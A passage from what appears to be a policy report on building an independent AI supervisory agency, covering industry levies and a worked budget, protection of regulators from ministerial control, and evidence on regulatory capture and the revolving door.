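Despite the lawsuits, every provider paid its 2025 fee by the deadline, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). That year the Commission had the equivalent of about 138 full-time staff on the supervisory work that the fee covers. It recruited later than planned and spent €15.7 million less than it had forecast. The rules require it to deduct the surplus from a later year's fees.

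| Year of supervision | Estimated cost | Carried over from earlier years | Total fees | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | €58.2m | – | €58.2m | €42.6m |
| 2026 | €54.3m | +€0.5m | €54.8m | – |
| 2027 | €58.5m | −€15.7m | €42.9m (planned) | – |

Google and Meta, which also develop frontier models, are already in this system because of their platforms, and OpenAI is about to join them. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, making it the first AI chatbot in that class. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* counts 28 designated services and gives January 2027 as the compliance date. If OpenAI makes a loss in the year used to calculate its fee, it will owe nothing, and profitable platforms such as Google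 will pay for its supervision.

The fee covers only work under the Digital Services Act, so it does not pay for the AI Office's supervision of OpenAI's models. A levy for that purpose could guarantee the total raised, as the platform fee does, but it should not cap each company's share based on profit or divide the total by user numbers. Some frontier developers lose money for years while they build the models that most need checking, and a model that a company uses only internally has no public users.

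Another EU levy avoids the problem with profits by basing the fee on turnover. GRIP's *DORA critical third-party oversight fee calculation rules published* reports that technology suppliers critical to banks and insurers pay for their own oversight this way, with a minimum fee of €50,000. Turnover is harder than profit to reduce through accounting, and a start-up that loses money still has some turnover.

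### A worked budget

Suppose a country wants an agency with 100 technical staff and 50 others. This is much larger than the 40-person agency that could review three major releases a year, so some staff would be free to follow models inside companies, build new tests and pursue several cases. The first column of figures below uses round guesses. The second replaces the staff costs with averages from the European Commission's *Overview of elements accounted for the estimation of the amount* (2026), which are €249,969 a year for an official or temporary agent and €135,293 for a contract agent, including social contributions, office space and IT.

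| Item | Round guesses | Commission staff costs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 technical staff | €18.0m (€180,000 each) | €25.0m |
| 50 other staff | €4.5m (€90,000 each) | €6.8m |
| Overhead, 25% of staff costs | €5.6m | Included |
| Computing and contracts | €15.0m | €15.0m |
| Litigation | €5.0m | €5.0m |
| Total | €48.1m | €51.8m |

The two totals are close. If the agency hired its technical staff on contract terms, as the AI Office does in its 2026 call, the second total would fall to about €40 million, but good candidates would be harder to hire.

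The €20 million for computing, contracts and litigation is less certain, but the Commission expects to spend €18.2 million on comparable items for the platforms in 2027, mostly on software, databases and outside expertise. Computing power for tests is probably a small part of the €20 million. The successful runs in the UK institute's test of OpenAI's models used about $7,000 of computing, though an agency that ran models on its own servers would need far more. The €5 million for litigation is a guess, because no published figure isolates that cost.

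The cost of technical staff affects the budget most. Raising it by half adds €11.3 million to the first total, including overhead. The same increase adds €7.5 million for computing and contracts, and less than €3 million for each of the other items. If the agency paid its technical staff €272,000 each, about the bottom of Anthropic's red-team pay range, the total would reach €59.6 million. In a smaller agency with 25 technical staff and 15 others, people and overhead would cost only €7.3 million, so the €20 million for everything else would make up most of the budget unless it was also cut.

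A €48.1 million levy on developers with combined revenue of €200 billion would take 0.024% of that revenue, or about two cents per €100. Paying the higher salaries would raise that to three cents. Companies of this size can afford either amount.

The rate depends far more on what counts as revenue. Alphabet, Google's parent, had revenue of $350 billion (more than €300 billion) in 2024, mostly from advertising. If the law counts the revenue of whole groups, the base could reach €1 trillion and the rate would fall to about 0.005%. If it counts only income from AI models, and that comes to €20 billion, the rate would rise to 0.24%. Counting only AI income looks fairer, but companies could then argue about how much of a search engine's income comes from the model behind it. Counting group revenue is simpler and would make Google pay most of the bill.

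Under the platform fee's cap, the agency could depend on Alphabet for almost its entire budget. Alphabet's 2024 profit was about $100 billion, so the agency could charge it up to €46 million. A developer that made a loss would pay nothing, however dangerous its models.

### Writing the levy

A better formula would collect half the budget in equal shares and half in proportion to revenue. With five developers and a budget of €48.1 million, each would pay €4.8 million plus a revenue-based share of the other half. A developer with 60% of the combined revenue would pay 40% of the budget instead of 60%. The fixed part should not burden small companies, since a company that can pay for a training run above the threshold for frontier developers is unlikely to be small.

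The drafter also has to decide who sets the levy's total. If the agency does, companies will suspect it of padding its costs, but a levy that ministers set every year protects the agency no better than a state budget. A reasonable compromise is for the legislature to set a five-year ceiling, adjusted for inflation, and for the agency to publish its actual spending each year, as the Commission does for the platforms. The five-year review should not become a negotiation with the companies over deadlines, as it did in American drug regulation.

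The fee formula should be in the law, or in another instrument the courts will accept, because the Commission lost a 2025 court case for setting out its method in the wrong kind of instrument. The law should also require companies to pay the fee while they challenge it.

Under the platform rules, the Commission must use any surplus to reduce later fees, which discourages inflated budgets but leaves no reserve for years when costs are unusually high. An agency facing two developers in court at once could need several times its usual litigation budget within months, so it should be able to keep a reserve for litigation.

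A levy cannot pay for the agency's first year if each year's fees fund the next, as they do for platform supervision in the EU. The European Commission (2024) reported that the EU budget covered its supervision of platforms until the end of 2023. An AI agency also needs state funding at the start, preferably for two years, because companies would otherwise be paying for evaluators the state had not yet hired.

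## Protecting the agency's decisions from ministers

A secure budget does little to protect an agency's independence if a minister can sack its head or reverse its decisions. Many governments give up these powers when they create a regulator, even though people who delegate a task usually want to keep control of it.

### Why a government would tie its own hands

Gilardi (2005), in *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, retells an example that the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott published in 1977. A government doesn't want anyone to build on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for flood defences there. People build houses anyway, because they expect the government to change its mind once families live there. It does, and pays for the defences.

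If a government promises to block dangerous AI models but a developer expects the minister to give in, the developer will train the model, sign up hospitals and banks as customers, and then point out how many jobs depend on the release. The developer has more reason to deal with the danger early if the decision belongs to an agency that the minister cannot overrule. This independence can also benefit developers, since the minister cannot use the agency to punish a company for its politics.

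A second motive for making regulators independent is fear of what a later government would do. Gilardi cites an account of British telecoms reform in which Conservative ministers under Margaret Thatcher favoured independent regulators partly because a later Labour government would find them harder to take over.

Gilardi tested both explanations on 106 regulators in 17 West European countries and seven sectors. Regulators of electricity and telecoms, where companies invest in networks they cannot move, had about twice as much formal independence as regulators of food, medicines and the environment. Independence was also greater where governments of different parties replaced each other fairly often, but lower where they alternated so fast that each could expect to return to office soon.

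Governments seem to protect regulators mainly to reassure investors, but an agency that can stop a product for safety reasons reassures the public instead. There are exceptions, such as Sweden's medicines regulator, which scored well above Spain's electricity regulator. Still, anyone designing an AI supervisor should expect ministers to resist protecting it.

Ministers have a serious argument for controlling the agency's decisions, because voters can remove a minister but not a regulator. As Ennser-Jedenastik explains in *Credibility vs. Control*, parties need control over policy to keep their promises to voters, but must give up some of it to make regulation credible. The agency's decisions are also not purely technical. Tests may show how much a model helps an attacker, but not how much extra risk a country should accept in return for better medicines. *Accountability and Independence*,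 a British guide to regulation, accepts that many regulatory decisions are essentially political choices, but also argues that regulators do better when politicians stay out of those decisions.

### An index of formal independence

Gilardi built an index to compare regulators' formal independence, meaning the protection written into the statute, on a scale from 0 (no independence) to 1 (full independence). Each answer to the index's questions has a fixed score. On the length of the head's term, an agency scores 1 for more than eight years, 0.6 for five years and 0 for no fixed term. On dismissal, it scores 1 if nobody can dismiss the head, 0.67 if dismissal is possible only for reasons unrelated to policy, and 0 if whoever appointed the head can dismiss them at will.

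The index groups its questions into five parts, averages the answers within each part, and then averages the five parts. In Gilardi's data, the mean score was 0.41 and the highest was 0.83. About a fifth of the cases scored 0 because a ministry regulated directly.

The table applies the index to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The first column of scores describes the law before June 2026, when the Supreme Court removed the commissioners' protection from dismissal.

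| Part | Questions | FTC before | FTC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of the agency | Length of term, who appoints, grounds for dismissal, other government posts, renewal, whether the law requires an independent person | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Board members | The same six questions | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Government and parliament | Whether a law states the agency's independence, duties to report to each, who besides a court can overturn decisions | 0.83 | 0.83 |
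| Money and organisation | Source of funds, control of the budget, internal structure, staffing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Powers | Whether the agency regulates alone or shares the job | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **Average** | | **0.49** | **0.47** |

The score for board members, 0.54, is the average of six answers. Commissioners serve seven years (0.8), and the president chooses them with the Senate's consent (0.75). Before the ruling, the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance (0.67). They may not hold another job (1), but the president can reappoint them without limit (0), and the law doesn't require them to be independent (0). The head scores lower because the president could always take the chair away from a commissioner. Some answers are judgement calls. For example, the agency scores 0.25 for powers because it shares responsibility for competition law with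 the Justice Department, although it does much of its consumer work alone.

The Supreme Court's ruling lowered the FTC's score by only 0.02 points. Even if the seven-year term now counts as a term at the president's discretion, the score is still about 0.45. But a commissioner whom the president can dismiss at any time is in a very different position from one who is safe for years. The score is an average, so it treats dismissal as one question among many, although weak protection against dismissal can undo most of the other protections.

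Gilardi (2002), in *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies*, acknowledges that the weights are arbitrary and counts the five parts equally because any other choice would be just as hard to defend. Some of the coding also looks doubtful for an AI supervisor. An agency funded entirely by industry fees gets full marks for its source of funds, so the American thrift office that depended on Washington Mutual would have scored well on that measure. A duty to report to parliament lowers the score, even though reporting need not give anyone control over decisions.

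The index is therefore most useful as a checklist for drafters, who can ask the reason for each low score. Spain's AESIA, for instance, scores zero on the question about other government posts because its president is a secretary of state.

### Whether the law predicts behaviour

An agency may have less independence in practice than its statute grants. In 2007, Martino Maggetti compared the formal and actual independence of 16 financial, competition and telecoms regulators in Europe. His measure of actual independence from politicians included how often agency staff met politicians, how many people moved between politics and the agency, how many appointees had party ties, and how much influence politicians had over the agency's budget and regulation. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010) summarise the study in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, reporting that formal independence was neither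 necessary nor sufficient for actual independence. Germany's financial regulator and Sweden's competition authority were more independent in practice than on paper, while Sweden's financial regulator and the Dutch telecoms regulator were less so.

Sixteen agencies are too few to determine the effect of formal independence. The estimate was positive, but its margin of error included both no relationship and a one-for-one relationship. Older agencies tended to be more independent. This finding may matter more to a new AI supervisor, which starts without a reputation or allies. Regulators active in European networks were also more independent, mostly of the companies they regulated.

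Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, used a cruder measure on a larger sample of 87 agencies in the same 17 countries as Gilardi's. They recorded when 321 chief executives took and left office. They counted an agency as less independent if its chiefs changed often, especially if they tended to leave within six months of a change of government.

Formal independence predicted actual independence only modestly. An increase of one standard deviation in formal independence raised actual independence by about a quarter of a standard deviation. A country's respect for the rule of law mattered about twice as much. To match Germany's financial regulator, Greece's would have needed almost the strongest statute in the sample and a legal culture like Norway's. Hanretty and Koop reasonably point out that a legislature can change a statute in a year, but not a legal culture.

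Long tenure is an imperfect sign of independence, because a chief executive may also keep the job by never annoying a minister. Hanretty and Koop found little sign of subservience among the 26 chiefs who had served at least 12 years, but this check did not cover those who had served for less time. The simple correlation between formal and actual independence was also almost zero (0.03), and the effect appears only after the analysis accounts for the rule of law and for how many parties would have to agree to a change of policy. Countries with weak legal traditions may write strong protections to compensate, which would hide the benefit in a raw comparison. Even so, the result depends on choosing the right controls.

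The study found that outright dismissals were rare, and that most politically motivated departures happened when a government declined to reappoint someone whose term had ended. After Labour came to power in Britain in 1997, the government did not reappoint the head of the Office of Fair Trading, and some observers thought the real reason was the head's refusal to open politically inspired inquiries. In Portugal, the government did not reappoint the head of the competition authority after disputes with ministers over cases against former state companies.

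A rule against dismissal would have helped neither of them, but a single non-renewable term would have, because they could not have hoped for reappointment. According to the *RSCAS Regulatory Agencies Report 2009* (2009), which covers 175 agencies in 88 countries, the typical regulator has a board on renewable five-year terms. A single seven-year term seems better for an AI supervisor because it outlasts most governments, though it also makes a poor appointment harder to correct.

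Ministers can also keep influence over an agency by choosing who runs it. *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (Ennser-Jedenastik, 2016) examined about 700 senior appointments to more than 100 agencies in 16 West European countries between 1996 and 2013. People with ties to a governing party were much more likely to be appointed at agencies with more formal independence, apparently because politicians used appointments to make up for the control they had lost. Party ties do not prove that anyone took instructions, but they weaken the assurance that ministers will not steer the agency's decisions.

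Strong protection from dismissal makes the appointment more important. An open competition with published criteria, a selection panel that includes outside experts, and a confirmation vote requiring some opposition support would make it harder to install a party loyalist. Few governments go this far. CommBox's *Being an Independent Regulator*, a summary of an OECD survey, notes that only eight of the regulators surveyed used a search committee to find a new chair.

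### Whether independent agencies decide better

Independence is worth defending only if it leads to better decisions. Britain's Financial Services Authority had more than 2,500 staff and was independent of ministers formally and in practice, as Gilardi and Maggetti note. It still failed to prevent the 2008 banking crisis, and the government broke it up.

*Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making* (Koop and Hanretty, 2018) offers some of the best evidence across many agencies. It covers competition authorities in 30 rich countries between 2005 and 2014, and measures quality by the one-to-five star ratings that the trade publication Global Competition Review gives each authority every year. The ratings combine the editors' judgement with a survey of people who deal with the authorities, mostly lawyers and economists. This measure suits AI supervision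 better than market outcomes would, because it reflects the work itself, such as the quality of investigations and the willingness to take on politically sensitive cases.

Competition authorities with more formal independence got better ratings, even after allowing for staff numbers, powers and the quality of the country's public administration. Larger authorities and those with more powers also did better. On these estimates, doubling an authority's competition staff improves its rating about as much as closing half the gap in formal independence between Britain's competition authority and the FTC. A government that can do only one of the two should probably assess its current agency's staffing and independence before choosing.

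Individual cases vary widely around the average. Germany's Federal Cartel Office had one of the lowest independence scores and finished the period with five stars. Mexico's authority had the highest score after a reform in 2013 and stayed at three stars. The reform also did not prevent Mexico's congress from abolishing the authority through a constitutional change in late 2024. A new body attached to the economy ministry took over the following year.

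The ratings have their own bias. Only about one in seven of the invited experts replied, and many of them represent companies before these authorities for a living. Koop and Hanretty also left out authorities that sit inside a ministry. Their results show that among agencies with some independence, those with more tend to do better work, but not whether a separate agency does better work than a ministry.

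### "Complete independence" in the EU Court

Much of the law on independence from ministers comes from European judges. The EU's 1995 data protection directive required national data protection authorities to act "with complete independence", and the European Commission took three countries to the Court of Justice for failing to meet that requirement.

The first case concerned the German states, whose governments could check whether data protection authorities were applying the law correctly to private companies. Germany argued that independence meant independence from those companies. In 2010 the Court ruled that complete independence excluded any outside influence, direct or indirect, including the government's. The mere risk of interference was enough, so the Commission did not have to show that a state had ever interfered. An authority could start deciding cases to avoid its supervisor's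 objections, which the judges called "prior compliance".

The EU Court of Justice ruled against Austria in 2012 because of how its data protection authority was organised, even though the authority was already free from instructions. Its managing member was a federal official with a superior in the Chancellery, its staff belonged to the Chancellery, and the chancellor had an unconditional right to information about all of its work. The Court thought that a civil servant whose promotion depends on a ministry may hesitate to act against it.

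Hungary replaced its data protection commissioner with a new authority and ended the commissioner's six-year term more than two years early. In 2014 the Court accepted Hungary's argument that a country may reorganise its institutions, but held that it must let the person in office finish the term. Otherwise a government could remove a regulator by reorganising the office.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation now contains most of these rules. It bars data protection authorities from taking instructions, lets governments dismiss their members only for serious misconduct or because they no longer meet the conditions for the job, and sets a minimum term of four years.

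### Whether the AI Act asks for less

Article 70 of the AI Act almost certainly requires less independence than EU data protection law does. It omits the word "complete", which much of the argument in the German case relied on, and all of the data protection regulation's specific rules on independence. The lawmakers knew the stronger wording and applied the data protection standard only to AI in sensitive fields such as law enforcement and migration. Ireland lists a minister as its contact point, which it could hardly do if that standard applied everywhere.

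One can still argue that Article 70 bars ministers from telling an authority how to decide a particular case. In a 2021 case about Germany's energy regulator, the Court said that independence in its ordinary sense means a body can act freely, shielded from instructions and pressure. In 2016 it also found that Spain could not dismiss the heads of its telecoms regulator before their terms ended simply because it was merging that regulator with others. But the energy and telecoms directives had explicit rules on instructions or dismissal, and Article 70 has none. Nobody has yet brought a case about it, so a government that wants a well-protected AI authority should put the protection in national law.

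### Two removals

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has strong staff and a good international reputation. In January 2025 its chair, Marcus Bokkerink, left less than halfway through a five-year term. The government had been pressing regulators to do more for economic growth, and the finance minister, Rachel Reeves, said that the authority needed someone who shared the government's strategic direction. Ministers appointed Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business, as interim chair.

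Bokkerink officially stepped down, so no court examined whether the government had grounds to dismiss him. The CMA's formal independence did not change, and any index based on statutes would give it the same score before and after he left.

The government had some justification for removing the chair. It had won an election promising growth, and the chair leads the board but does not decide the most serious merger cases, which go to independent panels. But the government could have left the chair in place and published new priorities for the authority. It did publish new priorities a few months later, in a formal "strategic steer".

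The departure still did harm that is hard to measure. Six weeks later, the CMA announced that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for a merger investigation. The decision may well have been right, and there is no evidence that the change of chair affected it. But outsiders can no longer be sure that it didn't, and every later decision in favour of a big technology company raises the same doubt. The EU judges had this problem in mind when they said that a supervisor must be above suspicion.

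In the United States, President Trump dismissed two Federal Trade Commission (FTC) commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025. According to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), Slaughter was told only that her staying on would be inconsistent with the administration's priorities, which is not one of the grounds for removal in the statute. A lower court ruled her dismissal unlawful under *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that also concerned a president's firing of an FTC commissioner.

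On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the president in *Trump v. Slaughter*. It overruled the 1935 precedent and held that the limits on dismissal infringe the president's constitutional authority over the executive branch. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now also remove the heads of many other independent agencies at will. The Federal Reserve seems to be an exception for now, because the president lost a companion case, described in the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*.

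Supporters of the ruling argue on democratic grounds that voters elect a president to run the executive branch, and that officials whom the president cannot dismiss are accountable to nobody. Critics reply that Congress, which voters also elect, chose to limit dismissals in 1914 and kept the limit for more than a century. AEI's *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation* argues that reduced independence makes regulation less predictable in practice. It notes that even well-meant White House coordination ties decisions more closely to changing political priorities.

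For an American AI supervisor, the ruling removes the most obvious protection. The bills before Congress would in any case put the regulator in the Commerce Department, under a secretary whom the president could always dismiss. Congress can still make interference visible by requiring the agency to publish its evaluators' findings before the secretary decides on a model, and requiring the secretary to give written reasons for departing from them. It could also require prompt notice to Congress of any dismissal, and leave state regulators free to act. None of this would stop a determined president, but a president who has to overrule a published test result risks more political damage than one who can intervene privately.

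### Who checks the agency

In the German case, the government also argued that officials outside its control had no democratic legitimacy. The judges replied that a parliament or government may appoint the agency's leadership, that the legislature defines the agency's powers and can require it to report to parliament, and that courts can review its decisions. Elected politicians can therefore set the rules and examine the results without deciding individual cases.

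For AI, the agency's statutory mandate needs the most work. A statute that tells an agency to prevent "unacceptable risk" leaves it to make political choices as well as technical ones. The legislature should specify, as far as it can, which harms count, how likely they must be and whether benefits can outweigh them. Ministers can add general priorities, provided they publish them and do not mention particular companies. The agency can then apply a defined standard, and parliament can judge the agency's work against it.

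Reporting to parliament can easily become a formality. Koop and Hanretty counted duties such as annual plans, budgets and activity reports, and found that authorities with more of them did not get better ratings. In most versions of the analysis, they did slightly worse. Reports take staff time, and an agency that has to submit its plans for approval may start to guess what politicians want. The study covers only the rules in the statutes, including whether parliament may summon the head of the agency, and not how parliaments use these powers. Parliaments probably learn more by asking the head to explain a few finished cases than by collecting another annual report. Members with security clearance could hear the confidential parts in private.

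A national audit office, which is independent of the government, can check whether an agency spends its money well, meets its deadlines and follows its own procedures. It should not review the agency's decisions on individual models, because its auditors are unlikely to understand a model better than the agency does.

Courts offer the strongest check, but they mostly hear complaints that the agency was too strict. A developer whose model the agency blocks has the money and the motive to sue. Members of the public rarely learn that the agency has let a dangerous model through, and even if they do, they may have no right to challenge the decision. The audit office could correct this imbalance by examining a sample of the cases that the agency closed without action, especially those where its own staff had found a fault. The law could also let affected people or consumer groups ask a court to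 make the agency give reasons for not acting.

Some governments will insist that ministers make the final decision. German merger law shows how to allow this without hidden pressure on the agency. If the Federal Cartel Office blocks a merger, the companies can ask the economics minister to allow it because of its wider benefits. An independent commission of experts publishes an opinion first, and the minister must give reasons, which a court can review. In 2016 the minister, Sigmar Gabriel, overruled the office and allowed the supermarket chain Edeka to take over a rival. A court in Düsseldorf suspended the permission within months, partly because it doubted his impartiality. The deal eventually went ahead after competitors dropped their objections.

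An AI law could copy this procedure. A minister who wanted a blocked model released, perhaps because the armed forces needed it, would have to overrule the agency in public, and the agency's finding that the model was dangerous would stay on the record. Companies might routinely appeal to the minister, so the law should allow overrides on only a few grounds, such as national defence, and keep the block in force until the minister has decided.

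## Limiting the influence of the companies supervised

Even if a law stops ministers from instructing an AI agency, the agency will still have contact with the companies it supervises. Evaluators read developers' documents, run tests on developers' servers and may well take their next job at a developer. This contact can lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry causes a lasting shift of regulation away from the public interest and towards its own.

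### How an industry gets its way

The economist George Stigler gave the best-known account of capture in 1971. If a rule costs each of 50 million households €2 a year and brings five companies €20 million each, every company has good reason to pay lobbyists to defend it, while hardly any household will spend time fighting it. The companies can also offer politicians the money and organised support they need. Stigler concluded that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit, especially rules that keep out new competitors.

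A 1991 paper by Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole models a regulator who depends on a company's information. For example, a company might be able to build a power station for €80 million but tell the government it needs €100 million. The regulator sometimes discovers the true cost. The government then pays €80 million if the regulator reports it and €100 million if the regulator keeps quiet. The company therefore gains €20 million from the regulator's silence and can offer the regulator anything up to that amount, perhaps as a well-paid job later. The government can reward regulators who report, or write contracts under which the company gains less by hiding its costs.

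An AI agency is unlikely to outbid a frontier developer that wants an evaluator to stay silent about a failed safety test. A developer with €20 billion in annual revenue takes in the whole €48 million budget of a 150-person agency in less than a day, and the evaluator's silence might protect months of sales. But the agency can reduce the value of one evaluator's silence, for instance by assigning the same test to a second evaluator, who would probably find the same failure.

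Companies rarely need to make a job offer to influence the officials who supervise them. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, point out that a bribe requires an explicit agreement, which a whistleblower can expose. The prospect of a job can influence officials without any agreement, because they can see where their predecessors went and how they had behaved in office, so an anti-corruption investigator has nothing to find.

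Companies can also influence regulators through a shared outlook, a process the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture. Regulators tend to accept the views of people they see as similar to themselves, admire or meet often, and may sincerely believe they are serving the public. This is likely in AI because officials who know they lack expertise seek it from those who have it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) notes that the dominant companies supplying that expertise have interests of their own.

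### The standard of proof

Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that people diagnose capture too easily. One of their examples is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president to keep the new federal railway commission because it would come to see things the railways' way. Scholars have long quoted the letter as evidence of capture, but it only records what one interested observer expected. They also object to Stigler's method of inferring a regulation's purpose from who gains by it, because almost any regulation makes somebody better off.

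Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who claims capture to do three things:

1. State what the public interest required, in terms that others could show to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest.
3. Show that the industry intended this and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused much of the shift.

The American thrift office that went easy on Washington Mutual would probably not meet the last part of Carpenter and Moss's standard for diagnosing capture, because its leaders already believed in light supervision. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some real cases, but they think false diagnoses are currently far more common.

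Moss and Carpenter distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off without the regulation or with a complete replacement, from weak capture, where industry influence reduces the regulation's benefits but leaves some. They suspect that most regulation is weakly captured and that strong capture is much rarer. Stigler's followers often recommend deregulation as the cure for capture, but where capture is weak, that would remove rules that still benefit the public.

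The high standard of proof suits accusations better than precautions. A legislature can require evaluators to declare job offers without proof that they have favoured a developer, just as a company can audit its accounts without evidence of theft. But safeguards have drawbacks, especially for recruitment, so the size of the danger matters.

Groups outside the AI industry may also put pressure on an agency. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that AI threatens the incomes of many established groups, such as lawyers, teachers and doctors, who could press a central regulator to restrict AI for their own benefit. An agency's safeguards should therefore cover everyone who lobbies it.

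### What the revolving door does

The movement of staff between a regulator and the companies it regulates, known as the revolving door, could weaken or strengthen supervision. An official who wants a job in the industry might be lenient with possible employers, or might enforce the rules vigorously to demonstrate valuable skills.

The second effect seems to dominate among trial lawyers at the SEC, the American stock market regulator. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of them left for private law firms. Those who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC had been tougher than their colleagues while they worked there. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile of such specialisation, rather than the median firm,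 was associated with 28% higher damages in the lawyer's earlier SEC cases, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive.

Some outcomes were weaker, however, when these lawyers worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or went to firms with many SEC alumni. More importantly, the study examines cases only after the SEC has filed charges, so it cannot show whether anyone dropped an investigation to please a future employer. In the New York Times article *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*, Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, said POGO had found contacts between current and former staff long before cases reached litigation.

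Bank regulators also show little sign of trading leniency for jobs. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected about 35,000 CVs of current and former regulators from a professional networking site. More regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was strict, whereas fewer should have left if leniency earned them jobs. Lucca and colleagues suggest that regulators may instead favour complicated rules, because employers then value their knowledge more. They describe their evidence as somewhat naive, since it compares totals by state and year and does not link any official's decisions to a later employer.

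*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) links patent examiners' decisions on more than a million American applications to the jobs they later took. The patent office distributes applications almost at random among the examiners in each specialty, so law firms cannot choose a friendly examiner or have a favourably disposed one pick out their best applications. Examiners who later joined a law firm had granted that firm 12.6% to 17.6% more patents. They had also granted 6.2% to 11% more to other firms in the same postal district as their future employer, presumably because they might have applied there too. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring. The patents granted to future employers were also of lower quality, with 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents.

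The nature of the work may explain much of the disagreement. An SEC lawyer shows skill by contesting cases openly, and the opposing defence firm can admire a tough opponent while its client pays the damages. A patent examiner decides alone, though a supervisor usually signs off the result, and the law firm gains directly from each approval.

The prospect of a job with a developer can push an AI evaluator toward either rigor or leniency. Finding a way past a developer's safeguards demonstrates skill, and the developer may want to hire whoever did it. But an evaluator can also help the developer by deciding that an ambiguous result is not worth another week of testing, or by choosing mild words for the summary, and few others will notice. These decisions are more like a patent examiner's. Researchers could detect such a bias among patent examiners with data on a million patents, but an agency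 that handles three major releases a year has too few cases to detect it. It is therefore safer if the evaluators who run a test do not decide alone whether to stop investigating a result.

### What Beim found at the New York Fed

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervised several of America's largest banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, it asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, why its supervisors had missed the danger. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), Beim interviewed dozens of employees on the condition that the results would stay secret. His 2009 report became public only later.

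Beim concluded that the greatest obstacle was the New York Fed's own culture. Examiners feared contradicting their bosses, who often made them fit their findings into an institutional consensus that weakened the findings. Examiners inside the banks relied on good relationships with bankers and often believed "a non-confrontational style" would help, according to the report as quoted in Bloomberg News' *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump*. Beim saw "excessive deference" to the banks and a reluctance to press them for changes.

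The report is based on interviews at one institution and has no comparison group, so it cannot show that deference caused the supervisors' failures. Its evidence also doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, because much of the problem came from the hierarchy inside the New York Fed, without pressure from banks. The role of hierarchy is the more useful finding for an agency designer, because an examiner who resists a company may still be overruled by a superior who wants to avoid conflict in a meeting.

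Beim urged the New York Fed to hire expert examiners who were willing to speak up, and to encourage them to do so. In 2011 it hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, to examine Goldman Sachs, and fired her about seven months later. Segarra, who had secretly recorded some 46 hours of meetings, claimed she was fired for refusing to soften a finding about the bank's policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied this, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit without deciding who was right about the bank. Either way, hiring outspoken people does limited good if the agency has no procedure for handling their disagreements.

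### How AI companies exert influence

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed experts from government, research and advocacy groups in January and February 2024 about industry influence on American AI policy. None of the experts worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The table shows the channels of influence they mentioned most.

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | Example |
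|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Presenting regulation as a loss in a race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Influence on academics | 10 | Funding laboratories that need computing power |
| Managing information | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
| Status | 7 | Treating only those who build AI as experts |
| Influence on the media | 7 | Not detailed here |

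Most interviewees did not think that industry had captured American AI policy. They mainly feared weak rules or none at all, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, which was Stigler's main concern. The interviewees also named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so it will be hard to meet the first part of Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture. With 17 interviews, the counts are evidence of what informed people worry about, but weak evidence of which channel of influence changes the most decisions.

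Lobbying is easier to measure. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023. In the same year, 77% of the AI meetings that senior European Commission officials registered were with industry. These figures describe access to officials, and officials who write rules for companies can be expected to spend much of their time with them.

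There have also been some prominent moves from politics to AI companies. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became an adviser to and shareholder in the AI developer Mistral, and lobbied for an exemption in the EU AI Act that would have helped it. An aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. Supervisors with powers over frontier models are so new that there is little record yet of where their staff go.

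*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, published in June 2026 by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, lists 27 methods of influence and identifies 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common were contentious readings of existing law and attempts to shape public debate. The most frequent justification was that regulation stifles innovation. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, and widely reported methods may matter less than unreported ones. Their list also includes conduct, such as breaking copyright law, that Carpenter and Moss would not call capture.

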